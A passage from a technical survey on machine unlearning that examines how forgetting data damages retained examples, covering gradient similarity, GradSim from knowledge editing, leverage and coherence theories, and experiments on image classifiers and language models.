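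Unlearning can damage a retained example even when its gradient is near zero. Suppose the forget and retain feature vectors have length 1 and a similarity of 0.9, the retain residual is 0, the forget residual is 0.1, and the step size is 0.1. The rule predicts that the first step does no damage. But each step of gradient ascent moves the retain output 90% as much as the forget output. After 20 steps, the forget residual is 0.67 and the retain residual is 0.52. The rule misses this damage because it comes from the curvature of the retain loss, which measures such as leverage take into account.

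Deep networks have a similar structure. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) uses the chain rule to split the loss gradient into the error at the output and the sensitivity of the output to the weights. The inner products of these sensitivities form the neural tangent kernel, which does not depend on the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets this kernel as a model-specific similarity between inputs. Using this kernel instead of loss gradients would avoid the problem of well-fitted examples, but a language model has an output for every word in its vocabulary, so the full kernel takes much more computation.

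The error factor can also make gradients large for reasons unrelated to stored knowledge, as Kim and colleagues found with requests to forget facts the model had never learned.

### GradSim and the ripple effects of editing

Before gradient cosine became common in unlearning research, it served to predict the side effects of knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model. An edit should carry over to facts that follow from it. If an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, for instance, the benchmark expects the model to say that he speaks Arabic. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict when this happens. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of the probabilities of two answers:

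$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big).$$

Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the edited fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for the related fact. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the usual log loss times a negative factor, which cancels in the cosine, so GradSim equals the cosine of the loss gradients.

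Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, two methods that locate the layers holding a fact and rewrite their weights. They used the RippleEdits benchmark and measured success by the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct and by the gain in the right answer's log-probability. The correlation between GradSim and these measures reached 0.85. The results formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the gap between the clusters instead of a steady relationship. They also say they have not shown causation.

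Three kinds of failure fit the idea that facts with similar gradients move together, whether or not they should.

- After the citizenship edit, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". GradSim between the original and negated statements was very high.
- Models sometimes gave "Syria" as the answer to a question about his language. For that question, the edited fact had a higher GradSim with the wrong answer "Syria" than with "Arabic".
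- Edits made in one language often failed to carry over to another in Baichuan, a Chinese–English model. GradSim across the languages was mostly near zero.

RippleEdits also has two tasks that test facts which should stay unchanged, and these come closest to measuring collateral damage. On them, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability. They take this to confirm that GradSim is specific to intended changes, but it is the study's most discouraging result for predicting unlearning damage.

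In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested GradSim more broadly on unedited facts, using 1,000 pairs of edited and control facts, three models and five editing methods. GradSim's rank correlation with the size of the change in the control facts ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. Their own measure, the cosine between activations at one intermediate layer, had correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. For Llama3, a separate layer-by-layer analysis, described as using the same pairs, gives only 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison, but even the lower figures are above GradSim's.

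In this comparison, activations predict the effects of editing better than GradSim does. The result may not hold for gradient ascent, because the editing methods change only a small group of layers and the activation measure is taken from the last layer of that group, while GradSim covers every weight. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so it doesn't count GradSim's ability to distinguish a gain from a loss.

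### Separating key proximity from gradient similarity

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the facts that should change with an edit from those that should not. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same were lost.

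They then sorted the edits into thirds by three properties of the original model. One is key-space coupling, the cosine between the activation vectors ("keys") that the edited layer uses to look up each fact. Another is the gradient cosine over the edited layer's weights, which they call pre-trained entanglement. The last is the density of the facts to preserve, measured by how tightly their keys cluster.

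| Property | Intended changes | Unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Key-space coupling | most frequent at moderate coupling | more frequent as coupling rises |
| Gradient cosine | more frequent as it rises, for most methods | weaker relationship |
| Density of preserved facts | no comparable gain | more frequent as density rises, the clearest pattern |

The non-monotonic pattern thus applies to key-space coupling and to intended changes. Huang and colleagues suggest that some proximity helps an edit spread, but that very close keys make it hard to give two facts different new answers. In unlearning, the facts to keep correspond to the facts that an edit should preserve, and for those, more proximity went with more damage. The peak at moderate coupling therefore doesn't imply that the closest retained facts will be safer.

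Density had the clearest relationship with damage. It describes only the facts to preserve, not their overlap with the edited fact, so a measure of forget–retain overlap alone could miss it. The comparison divides naturally occurring edits in one model into thirds, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the pattern.

### Practical limits

Gradients take a lot of memory and computation at the scale of language models. Baser and colleagues report that one full gradient for Llama3-8B takes about 32 gigabytes, while their activation vector takes 16 kilobytes. Comparing two facts took 0.92 seconds and 92 gigabytes of memory with gradients, and 0.31 seconds and 32 gigabytes with activations. Storing a gradient for each of the 11,427 facts in their collection would take about 367 terabytes.

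The definition in *Stiffness* suggests a way to get the inner products with less computation. A researcher can compute the forget gradient once, take a tiny step along it, and measure how much the loss on each retained example changes. Dividing each change by the step size gives the inner product without computing a separate gradient for each retained example. The step must be large enough for the change to exceed rounding error. This method does not give the cosine, which also requires the length of each retain gradient.

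Another way to save memory is to use only some of the weights. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* plots gradient similarity for a single late layer of its image classifiers. A single-layer measurement can be misleading because the full inner product is the sum of the inner products for all the layers. If two layers contribute +5 and −4, the total is +1, but someone who measured only the second layer would wrongly conclude that forgetting helps the retain data. Using only some of the weights is appropriate when unlearning will change only those weights. For example, developers can train adapters, which are small sets of added weights, while the original model stays frozen. A gradient over the adapter's weights predicts the effect of adapter updates, but not of full fine-tuning.

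Averaging gradients can also hide damage. Suppose the forget gradient is (1, 0) and two retained examples have gradients (10, 0) and (−10, 0). A forgetting step harms one and helps the other, but their average gradient is zero. Averaging may also explain a result that Chen and colleagues found with Llama-2-7B on a version of TOFU. When they put paraphrases of the forget data into the retain set, the estimated inner product rose only from 0.00040 to 0.00061.

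A more basic problem arises when the retain set is all the remaining training data. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the average forget and retain gradients, weighted by set size, sum to zero. If the forget set is 10% of the data, then $g_R = -g_F/9$. Unless both gradients are zero, their cosine is −1 for every possible forget set, even one full of near-duplicates of retained examples. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, but a negative cosine at the original model is still weak evidence of low overlap. Using gradients for individual retained examples or small groups avoids this cancellation.

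Finally, gradients change during unlearning. Kim and colleagues use the rule only to predict the sign and order of effects over a single step, and recompute it at every step. Chen and colleagues estimate that the linear approximation has an error below 1% per step at their learning rate, but their estimate is for a step's effect on the same example that produced it. When forget and retain gradients are nearly perpendicular, the predicted effect is close to zero and the error can easily exceed it.

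The original gradients also may not stay valid for a whole run, even if the error at each step is small. Chen and colleagues saw the inner product increase over 25 epochs of unlearning on CIFAR-10, so the starting value understated the later conflict. *CURE* (2026) found that the update direction switched frequently in the early steps when a Llama-2 film recommender unlearned data. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows mathematically that gradient ascent on the usual cross-entropy loss can make weights and gradients grow without bound.

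A measurement on the original model could still rank retained examples by risk if their relative sensitivity changed little during unlearning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* assumes this kind of stability for ordinary training. Unlearning by gradient ascent pushes a model away from its trained state, so the assumption needs to be tested separately for that method.

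## Why should overlap lead to damage?

The gradient rule covers one small step, but an unlearning run takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. Researchers have analysed simplified models that they can solve with algebra to explain the damage at the end of a run. The results support the idea that damage reaches the retain data through structure it shares with the forget data. They also show that the right measure of that structure depends on the unlearning method, and that overlap can sometimes prevent forgetting instead of spreading it.

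### Gradient ascent in linear regression

Dolgova and Stich start with linear regression, where the output is the inner product of the weights and a fixed feature vector. They delete one example, with features $x_F$, and run gradient ascent on its squared loss. Every step moves the weights along $x_F$ and in no other direction. The output for a retained example with features $x_R$ therefore moves by a fixed fraction of the movement at the deleted example:

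$$\frac{\langle x_R, x_F\rangle}{\|x_F\|^2}.$$

Meanwhile, the error on the deleted example grows by a factor of $1 + 2\eta\|x_F\|^2$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size. Let $G$ be the total growth over $T$ steps, which is that factor raised to the power $T$. The expected loss on the retained example then exceeds the retrained reference's loss by

$$\sigma^2\,(G - 1)^2 \left(\frac{\langle x_R, x_F\rangle}{\|x_F\|^2}\right)^2,$$

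plus terms that shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels and $n$ is the number of training examples.

Suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and $\eta = 0.05$. After 10 steps, the excess loss is $2.06\sigma^2$ for a retained example whose inner product with the deleted one is 0.9, and $0.23\sigma^2$ for one whose inner product is 0.3. Tripling the overlap therefore multiplies the damage by nine. After 20 steps, both excess losses are about 13 times larger, but their ratio is still nine. In this model, overlap measured before unlearning correctly ranks the retained examples by damage throughout the run.

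Because the inner product is squared, a value of −0.9 does as much harm as one of 0.9. Under the first-order gradient rule, by contrast, the sign determines whether performance on the retained example improves or worsens. With many training examples, the errors on the deleted and retained examples are nearly uncorrelated, so these first-order effects cancel on average. The squared change in the output does not cancel, because it always adds to the loss.

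The proposition uses the inner product rather than the cosine, so a retained vector twice as long has four times the excess loss. It also assumes more training examples than features, which prevents the model from fitting the noise perfectly. Without noise, the original model would fit the deleted example exactly, the gradient would be zero, and gradient ascent would not change the model. Large networks often come close to fitting their training data exactly, so the proposition predicts where damage occurs better than how large it is.

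### Random relabelling

For random relabelling, Dolgova and Stich switch to logistic regression and assume the opposite of before, that there are at least as many features as examples. They also assume that the original model and the retrained reference produce the same logit, the score that is converted into a probability, for each retained training example. Damage to those examples is therefore the same whether it is measured against the original model or the retrained reference.

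At each step, every deleted example gets a new label by coin flip. If there is no weight decay (a small shrinkage of all weights at every step), the change in a retained example's logit is a weighted sum of the changes at the deleted examples:

$$\Delta z_R = a^\top \Delta z_F, \qquad a = (X_F X_F^\top)^{-1} X_F\, x_R.$$

The weights $a$ combine the feature vectors of the forget set to give the retained example's projection onto their span. Suppose two deleted examples have features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a retained example has features (0.6, 0.3, 0.74), so the weights are 0.6 and 0.3. If relabelling lowers the deleted examples' logits by 3 and 2, the retained logit falls by 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.4, even though no update used the retained example.

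A long projection makes damage possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the retained example is instead at (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), and the deleted examples belong to opposite classes, with logits of 4 and −4. Random labels pull both logits to zero, so the changes are −4 and +4. Their effects on the retained logit cancel, so it doesn't change. When all the deleted examples come from one class, their logits move in the same direction, so cancellation is less likely. The length of the projection may therefore predict damage better for forget sets from a single class than for mixed ones.

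The same weights determine how much the result varies between runs. The sequence of random labels can have a larger effect on retained examples with a large component in the forget span, so a single run gives a less reliable estimate of their damage.

Overlap also becomes less informative in long runs. With weight decay, random relabelling eventually drives all the weights to zero, and the model then gives every input a probability of one half. Suppose a retained example has a logit of 4 and no overlap with the forget set, and weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step. Its logit falls by 0.08 after 20 steps and by 3.46 after 2,000. Dolgova and Stich's claim that damage concentrates near the forget set therefore applies to runs short enough for the effect of relabelling to outweigh this general shrinkage. They argue that this is usually the case in practice.

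### Why fine-tuning on retain data leaves some damage

Many methods combine random relabelling with ordinary training on retain data. Dolgova and Stich analyse the case where this training uses the whole retain set, runs to convergence and has vanishingly small weight decay. The retained training examples then recover fully, with expected logits that match those of the retrained reference, but new examples might not recover.

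For example, suppose one retained example is at (1, 0) with a target logit of 5, and one deleted example of the same class is at (0.8, 0.6). The retrained reference is (5, 0), the shortest weight vector that fits the retained example. Relabelling with fine-tuning must also give the deleted example an average logit of 0, so its weights settle at (5, −6.67).

| Example | Features | Logit, retrained reference | Logit, relabelling with fine-tuning |
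|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | (1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Deleted | (0.8, 0.6) | 4 | 0 |
| New | (0.9, 0.44) | 4.5 | 1.57 |
| New | (0.7, 0.71) | 3.5 | −1.23 |

The retained example shows no damage, but the model's confidence falls sharply on one new example and it misclassifies the other. Testing on the fine-tuning data would not detect this damage. This problem is especially serious for language models because their retain set is only a sample.

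The damage comes from both overlap and the wrong unlearning target. The retrained reference model still gives the deleted example a logit of 4, because a similar example remains in the training data, but random labels push the unlearned model's logit to 0. If unlearning had targeted 4 instead, the two models would agree on every row. Dolgova and Stich call this problem target mismatch, and they base their remedy on approximating the retrained model's predictions for the deleted data.

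### Leverage and the curvature of the retain loss

Dolgova and Stich's gradient ascent has no retain term to resist the change. GradDiff has one, and this changes which kind of overlap matters. The analysis comes from *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026), whose first author, Xingjian Zhao, is not the Zhao of the entanglement score. The paper studies the gap between the unlearned model's outputs and those of the retrained reference.

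In linear regression with squared loss, let $X_R$ and $X_F$ hold the features of the retain and forget sets. The curvature of the retain loss is $H_R = \frac{1}{n}X_R^\top X_R + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation. A direction has high curvature if the retain data vary strongly along it, so that a small movement of the weights costs a lot of retain loss. For any set of examples with features $X_A$, leverage is

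$$K_{AF} = X_A H_R^{-1} X_F^\top.$$

- Forget self-leverage, $K_{FF}$, is high for forget examples that point in directions the retain data barely cover.
- Retain cross-leverage, $K_{RF}$, is high when a change at the forget examples carries over strongly to the retained ones.

If GradDiff's forget term has a weight of $\rho$, setting $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary retraining. For any other $\rho$ that leaves the problem with a minimum, the output gap is

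$$X_A\theta_{\text{GradDiff}} - X_A\theta_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{\rho}{n}\,K_{AF}\left(I - \frac{\rho}{n}K_{FF}\right)^{-1} e_F,$$

where $e_F$ holds the retrained reference's errors on the forget set. The inverse, which contains self-leverage, amplifies those errors. $K_{AF}$ then transfers the result to the outputs of interest, so damage to the retain set passes through $K_{RF}$.

Suppose one forget example has an error of 1, a self-leverage of 0.5 and a cross-leverage of 0.3 with one retained example, where both leverages are already divided by $n$.

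| $\rho$ | Amplification | Gap on the forget example | Gap on the retained example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1.8 | 10 | 9.00 | 5.40 |

Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1 triples the gap, and at $\rho = 2$ the problem has no minimum. The ratio of the two gaps is always 0.6, the cross-leverage divided by the self-leverage.

Leverage also determines how far retraining moves the outputs. In this example, retraining shifts the retained output by 0.20 from the original model, and GradDiff with $\rho = 0.5$ shifts it by another 0.20 in the same direction. Damage measured against the original model would therefore be 0.40, but any unlearning method that matched retraining would produce half of that change.

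### Why the method determines the measure

A plain inner product weights all directions equally, whereas leverage divides by curvature. Suppose the retain curvature is 10 along the first feature and 0.1 along the second, and the deleted example is at (1, 1). Retained examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same inner product with it. The table shows how much each retained output moves, as a share of the movement at the deleted example.

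| Retained example | Gradient ascent | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a common direction | 50% | 1% |
| (0, 1), a rare direction | 50% | 99% |

Under GradDiff, the many retained examples along the first feature hold the weights in place there, so the weights move almost entirely along the second. An unusual retained example is therefore at much greater risk of damage than a typical one with the same inner product.

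If the retain data covered the deleted example's directions ten times more densely, the curvature there would be ten times higher and all the leverages would fall tenfold. GradDiff at a fixed $\rho$ would do less damage, but it would also change the deleted example's output less. To forget as much as before, a developer would have to raise $\rho$ tenfold, and the retained outputs would then move as far as before if the retrained error were the same. So overlap can appear to reduce damage when the strength of unlearning is fixed, even though it doesn't reduce damage when the amount of forgetting is fixed.

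Xingjian Zhao and colleagues derive similar formulas for other methods. The formulas for NPO with a retain term and for SimNPO, a variant that needs no reference model, also use leverage but weight each forget example. The formula for pure gradient ascent uses plain inner products and has no retain curvature. A Newton step, a single update that accounts for curvature, reaches the retrained reference exactly in linear regression.

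The weights on the forget term can matter more than the overlap. With SimNPO's default setting, these weights fell to about 0.0001 when the forget set was a whole class of digits. The forget term then had almost no effect, and the model ended up close to the retrained reference regardless of the leverage. NPO behaved the same way with that setting.

### Tests on small image classifiers

For deep networks, the researchers replace the features with the sensitivities of the outputs to the weights, computed at the retrained reference. The formula is then only approximate, and it holds only near that reference. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 24 units. For CIFAR-10, they trained a similar small network on top of a fixed image encoder, so unlearning could not change the encoder's features.

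The table shows how well the predicted gaps correlated with the actual gaps on 256 retained examples, averaged over ten runs.

| Data | Forget set | GradDiff, leverage | GradDiff, plain inner products | Gradient ascent, leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | one class | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | one class | 0.87 | 0.74 | −0.04 |

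For GradDiff, leverage did better than plain inner products (the Euclidean control) in all four settings, which supports the claim that retain curvature matters. The predicted sizes were less accurate, with errors on the retained examples between 31% and 84% of the actual gap.

The leverage prediction failed for pure gradient ascent, and replacing leverage with plain inner products did not help. Without a retain term, nothing keeps the model near the retrained reference, and its final outputs were far outside the region where the approximation applies. Developers stop gradient ascent early, but the formula describes only the point where a method settles. Dolgova and Stich's result covers a limited number of steps, but only for a linear model.

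The successful tests are seriously limited because the researchers started GradDiff from the retrained reference. On MNIST, it ended within 0.005 of that model in weight space, while the original model was more than 3 away. When they started one MNIST run from the original model, as a developer would have to, GradDiff settled at a different solution and the correlation on the forget set fell to about zero. The tests therefore confirm the formula close to the retrained reference, but do not show that it predicts where ordinary unlearning ends up.

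A separate MNIST comparison, which did start from the original model, compared 300 runs that each deleted 200 random images with 30 runs that each deleted a whole class, or about 400 images. With GradDiff, the typical gap in retained logits rose from 0.009 for random deletion to 0.031 for class deletion. The retrained reference's errors on the forget set grew 4.6-fold, while the norm of the cross-leverage grew only 1.3-fold. Doubling the size of the forget set would by itself raise that norm about 1.4-fold, so the typical leverage between two examples did not increase. Whole-class deletion did more damage mainly because a model that has never seen a digit makes large errors on it, and a measure of overlap alone would not capture this effect.

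These gaps are small because GradDiff was almost the same procedure as retraining, rather than because of overlap. The researchers set $\rho$ to about 0.001 on average to keep GradDiff stable, and they used the same optimiser settings and number of steps as for the retrained reference. The Newton step should have had no gap, but its gap was 0.42 to 0.47 on the retained digits, so the linear result does not carry over reliably even to a very small network.

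### Leverage scores on a language model

Computing full leverage for a language model requires too much computation. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, the researchers restricted the calculation to an adapter with 5.6 million weights and used a rough approximation of the curvature. They scored each retained question by adding up the size of its leverage with each forget question. The scores used only the original model, so they were available before unlearning.

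Damage is the absolute difference between a question's loss under the unlearned model and its loss under the retrained reference. The table gives rank correlations over 400 retained questions and three runs, alongside those for a simple baseline. The baseline is the length of the question's own gradient when the model forgets 2 authors, and the question's loss when it forgets 10.

| Method | Authors forgotten | Leverage score | Simple baseline |
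|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff | 10 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 2 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 10 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SimNPO | 10 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The leverage scores were far better than chance. In the case with the highest correlation (NPO with 2 authors), the quarter of questions with the highest scores had an average gap 3.7 times that of the lowest quarter. But the scores were only about as good as the baselines, and were slightly or clearly worse in four of the five cases. The baselines, a question's gradient length and its loss, contain no information about the forget set. The leverage score also grows with gradient length, so some or all of its success may come from identifying sensitive questions rather than measuring overlap.

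Predictions were weaker on the forget data, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.29 in four cases and zero for NPO with 2 authors. The scores also could not predict the size of each question's change in loss from the original model. Even after the researchers fitted the best scale, an error of roughly 60% to 80% remained, and the scale varied between checkpoints. They suggest that the rough curvature and early stopping may be responsible, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

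### Coherence and resistance to unlearning

The leverage formula describes where GradDiff settles. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, ask whether a similar method moves the weights away from the original model at all. Their update lowers the loss on a random batch of retain data and raises it on a random batch of forget data. They assume that the original model fits every training example so well that each example's gradient is zero. Near the original weights, each example's gradient equals its curvature matrix $H_i$ multiplied by the displacement from those weights.

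They measure the alignment of two examples by $\|H_i^{1/2}H_j^{1/2}\|_F$, which equals $\sqrt{\text{Tr}(H_iH_j)}$. In linear regression with squared loss, $H_i = x_ix_i^\top$, so the alignment is $|\langle x_i, x_j\rangle|$, the absolute value of the inner product in Dolgova and Stich's formula.

To cover both sets, Chang and Khanna form every pair of a retained example $r$ and a forget example $f$, and average their curvatures as $D_{rf} = pH_r + qH_f$. The weights $p$ and $q$ add up to 1 and depend on the batch size, the set sizes and the strength of forgetting. The squared alignment of two pairs then splits into three parts:

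$$\underbrace{p^2\,\text{Tr}(H_rH_{r'})}_{\text{retain–retain}} + \underbrace{pq\,[\text{Tr}(H_rH_{f'}) + \text{Tr}(H_fH_{r'})]}_{\text{retain–forget}} + \underbrace{q^2\,\text{Tr}(H_fH_{f'})}_{\text{forget–forget}}.$$

Coherence, $\kappa$, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these alignments, divided by the largest curvature of any single pair. Chang and Khanna prove that random variation between batches drives the model away from its original minimum if the largest eigenvalue of the average $D_{rf}$ is at least

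$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\kappa}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)\,n_F\sqrt{n_R/B - 1} + \alpha\, n_R\sqrt{n_F/B - 1}\right)},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\alpha$ is the weight on forgetting, and $n_R$ and $n_F$ are the set sizes. Higher coherence raises this threshold, so the model is harder to dislodge. With 50 examples in each set, increasing the batch size from 10 to 25 doubles the threshold, exactly as doubling the coherence would. Chang and Khanna explain that when the retain and forget sets have similar curvature, descent on one cancels ascent on the other and the weights hardly move.

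In simulations with artificial curvature matrices, the threshold closely matched the actual boundary between staying and leaving. The simulations satisfy the theory's assumptions by design, so they test the mathematics but not whether it applies to real networks. Chang and Khanna acknowledge that computing a curvature matrix for every example is impractical for large models.

They say that high coherence between the forget and retain sets makes forgetting harm retained performance, but their theorem concerns only how far the weights move. They count leaving the original minimum as successful unlearning, but a model that leaves it may lose its retained abilities too. Because $\kappa$ combines all three parts, similarity among the retained examples alone can make it high, even when the two sets have little in common.

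Chang and Khanna also predict that memorised examples are easier to forget, because a model fits them through unusual features that few other examples share. They support this by comparing coherence at low and high signal-to-noise ratios. But the comparison divides one upper bound by another, and the quotient does not bound coherence itself. The results at the two extremes also differ by at most a factor of two.

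An experiment on CIFAR-10 added random noise to the images to encourage memorisation. After 450 steps of unlearning, the average forget loss was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a moderate amount and 5.6 with the most. The difference between the first two losses is well within the variation between runs. The results include no retain losses, so they can't show whether removing the memorised images also did less damage to the retain data.

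Chang and Khanna suggest that random relabelling works because it reduces coherence. This can't be the reason in logistic regression, where the curvature of the loss does not depend on the label. Relabelling works there by giving the deleted examples a non-zero gradient, which breaks the theory's assumption that all gradients are zero. Dolgova and Stich explain the effect more directly. In their account, the new targets change the model's outputs on the deleted examples, and the overlap carries that change to neighbouring examples.

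### What the theories agree on and leave out

In the linear models, when unlearning changes the output for a single deleted example, the output for a retained example changes in proportion to the overlap between the two examples. For gradient ascent and for random relabelling without weight decay, the proportion depends on plain inner products. For GradDiff, it depends on inner products corrected for the curvature of the retain loss. Chang and Khanna's coherence affects whether the model moves in the first place. Their result fits the leverage formula, in which dense retain data around the forget set reduce movement at a fixed strength of unlearning.

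In all three theories, damage also depends on something besides overlap, so two forget sets with the same overlap can cause different amounts of damage. Dolgova and Stich's results also depend on the error on the deleted data or the mismatch between that data's new targets and the retrained model's predictions. The leverage formula also depends on the retrained reference's errors, and the stability threshold depends on batch size and learning rate.

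Every derivation keeps the features fixed or assumes that the model stays close to a known point. None covers an early-stopped run on a full language model, where the representations change. The theories also leave out methods that act on activations. Xingjian Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude RMU because it changes intermediate representations instead of working through the output loss. The errors and target logits in these formulas have no direct equivalent in RMU. A theory for RMU would need to describe how changing the activations on forget text changes those on retain text at the layers RMU edits. Until then, only experiments can support the claim that overlap causes damage under RMU.

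## Are the retained examples nearest the forget set damaged most?

In the linear models, damage to a retained example grows with its overlap with the deleted data. Researchers can test this on a trained network by sorting the retained examples by similarity to the forget set and checking which ones the unlearned model gets wrong. Several experiments have found the highest rates of damage among the nearest examples. In most of these experiments, however, the nearest examples also share a label or a topic with the forget set, so it is hard to tell whether the damage comes from the measured similarity or from the shared label or topic.

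### Deleting a digit and half the couches

Dolgova and Stich first used all the nines in MNIST as the forget set. They unlearned them with either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random relabelling on the forget images alone, then compared accuracy on each remaining digit with that of the retrained reference. Over ten runs, both methods did more damage to the digits whose representations were closer to those of the nines. The trend is based on only nine digits, but none of them shares a label with the forget set, so a shared label can't explain it.

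A CIFAR-100 experiment compared several methods for unlearning half the couch pictures. Influence unlearning uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how deleting those pictures would change the weights, and AMUN is an adversarial method. The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of the retrained reference, in percentage points.

| Method | All retained pictures | Retained couches | Unseen couches |
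|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −1.3 | −33.1 | −18.6 |
| Influence unlearning | −0.3 | −25.0 | −17.6 |
| SalUn | −5.6 | −18.5 | −6.6 |
| AMUN | −5.6 | −12.6 | +4.8 |
| Random relabelling | −5.3 | −11.4 | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on retain data | −5.8 | −4.5 | +9.0 |

Every method that acts on the forget set damaged the retained couches more than retained pictures in general. Fine-tuning, which never uses the forget images, did not, which suggests that couches are not simply easier to damage than other classes. Average accuracy over all retained pictures can hide this damage. When 90% of the couches were deleted, influence unlearning's accuracy was only 2.1 points below the reference on all retained pictures, but 81.2 points below on the remaining couches.

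The results for unseen couches are less consistent, and three methods matched or beat the retrained reference model. Retraining itself makes a model worse at recognising couches, while these three methods left much of the old knowledge in place. After random relabelling, for example, the model still recognised 73.2% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the reference. Incomplete forgetting can therefore hide damage to unseen examples similar to the forget set.

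Dolgova and Stich also grouped the pictures by their cosine similarity to the average forget embedding. The gap to the reference grew with similarity, for both retained and unseen pictures, and was larger at 90% deletion than at 50%. They report the same pattern for five other classes and for SVHN, a set of house number photographs. But when the forget set is part of one class, the most similar pictures will mostly come from the rest of that class, so these experiments, unlike the MNIST experiment, do not separate the effect of similarity from that of a shared label.

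### Retained facts sorted by similarity

Facts in a language model have no class labels, so they allow a different test. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) turned entries from Wikidata, a public database, into questions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. If, for example, the fact to forget is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, the facts to keep are also about Einstein but involve unrelated relations, such as his birthplace, and their answers are more than three links from the forgotten answer in the database.

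Dahal and colleagues calculated each retained question's average cosine similarity to the forget questions and compared the top and bottom quarters after unlearning. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.85 in the least similar quarter (mean cosine 0.48) and 0.75 in the most similar quarter (mean cosine 0.61). They conclude that damage falls mainly on facts whose representations are close to those of the targeted facts.

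This ten-point gap is weak evidence for that conclusion. Dahal and colleagues do not report each quarter's probability before unlearning, so the most similar quarter may have started below the 0.916 average for all retained questions. Those questions may also be easier to damage, whatever the model forgets. On TOFU, for instance, leverage scores predicted damage only about as well as simple baselines that ignored the forget set.

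Damage may not change steadily with similarity either. After unlearning Llama-3 with Dahal and colleagues' method, the average probability over all retained questions was 0.852. If the figures for the quarters come from the same run, the two middle quarters must average about 0.90, which is higher than either outer quarter. The range of similarity was also narrow, and only 1.6% of retain–forget pairs had a cosine above 0.8, so the experiment provides little evidence about very close neighbours.

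Dahal and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the representations of a forget input and another input, and let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights. If the sensitivity of representations to the weights varies smoothly, with constant $L$, then

$$\|\Delta z_j\| \ge \|\Delta z_i\| - L\,\|z_j - z_i\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|.$$

Suppose the forget representation moves by 1 and $L\|\Delta\theta\| = 2$. A neighbour 0.2 away must then move by at least 0.6. For an input 0.5 or more away, the lower bound is zero or negative, so it is uninformative. The result shows that sufficiently close representations must move, but it doesn't show that distant ones stay still. A representation can also move without changing the answer.

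### Neighbours that share a label

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, divide the retain set into adjacent and remote parts by category, without measuring distance. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, such as "fish", and made it forget aquarium fish. The four other kinds of fish were adjacent, and the remaining 95 classes were remote.

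The table gives accuracy on the training pictures after unlearning. The original model scored almost 100% on all three groups. SCRUB raises the forget loss and lowers the retain loss while imitating the original model. DELETE uses separate distillation terms for forgetting and retention, and Munba treats these two goals as a bargaining problem.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes |
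|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 70.5% | 72.8% | 91.3% |
| Munba | 33.8% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| SCRUB | 4.5% | 58.7% | 82.7% |
| SalUn | 3.2% | 52.3% | 86.4% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| Two-stage method | 0.0% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

The two-stage method is Cheng and colleagues' own remedy. Among the other methods, the three that nearly eliminated recognition of aquarium fish did far more damage to other fish than to remote classes. Munba damaged both groups about equally, but it also left the model better able to recognize aquarium fish.

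This is probably largely because aquarium fish and other fish share the label "fish". An unlearning method can lower accuracy on aquarium fish by making the model less likely to predict "fish" for any image, which also lowers accuracy on all other fish, including those whose embeddings are far from the aquarium fish.

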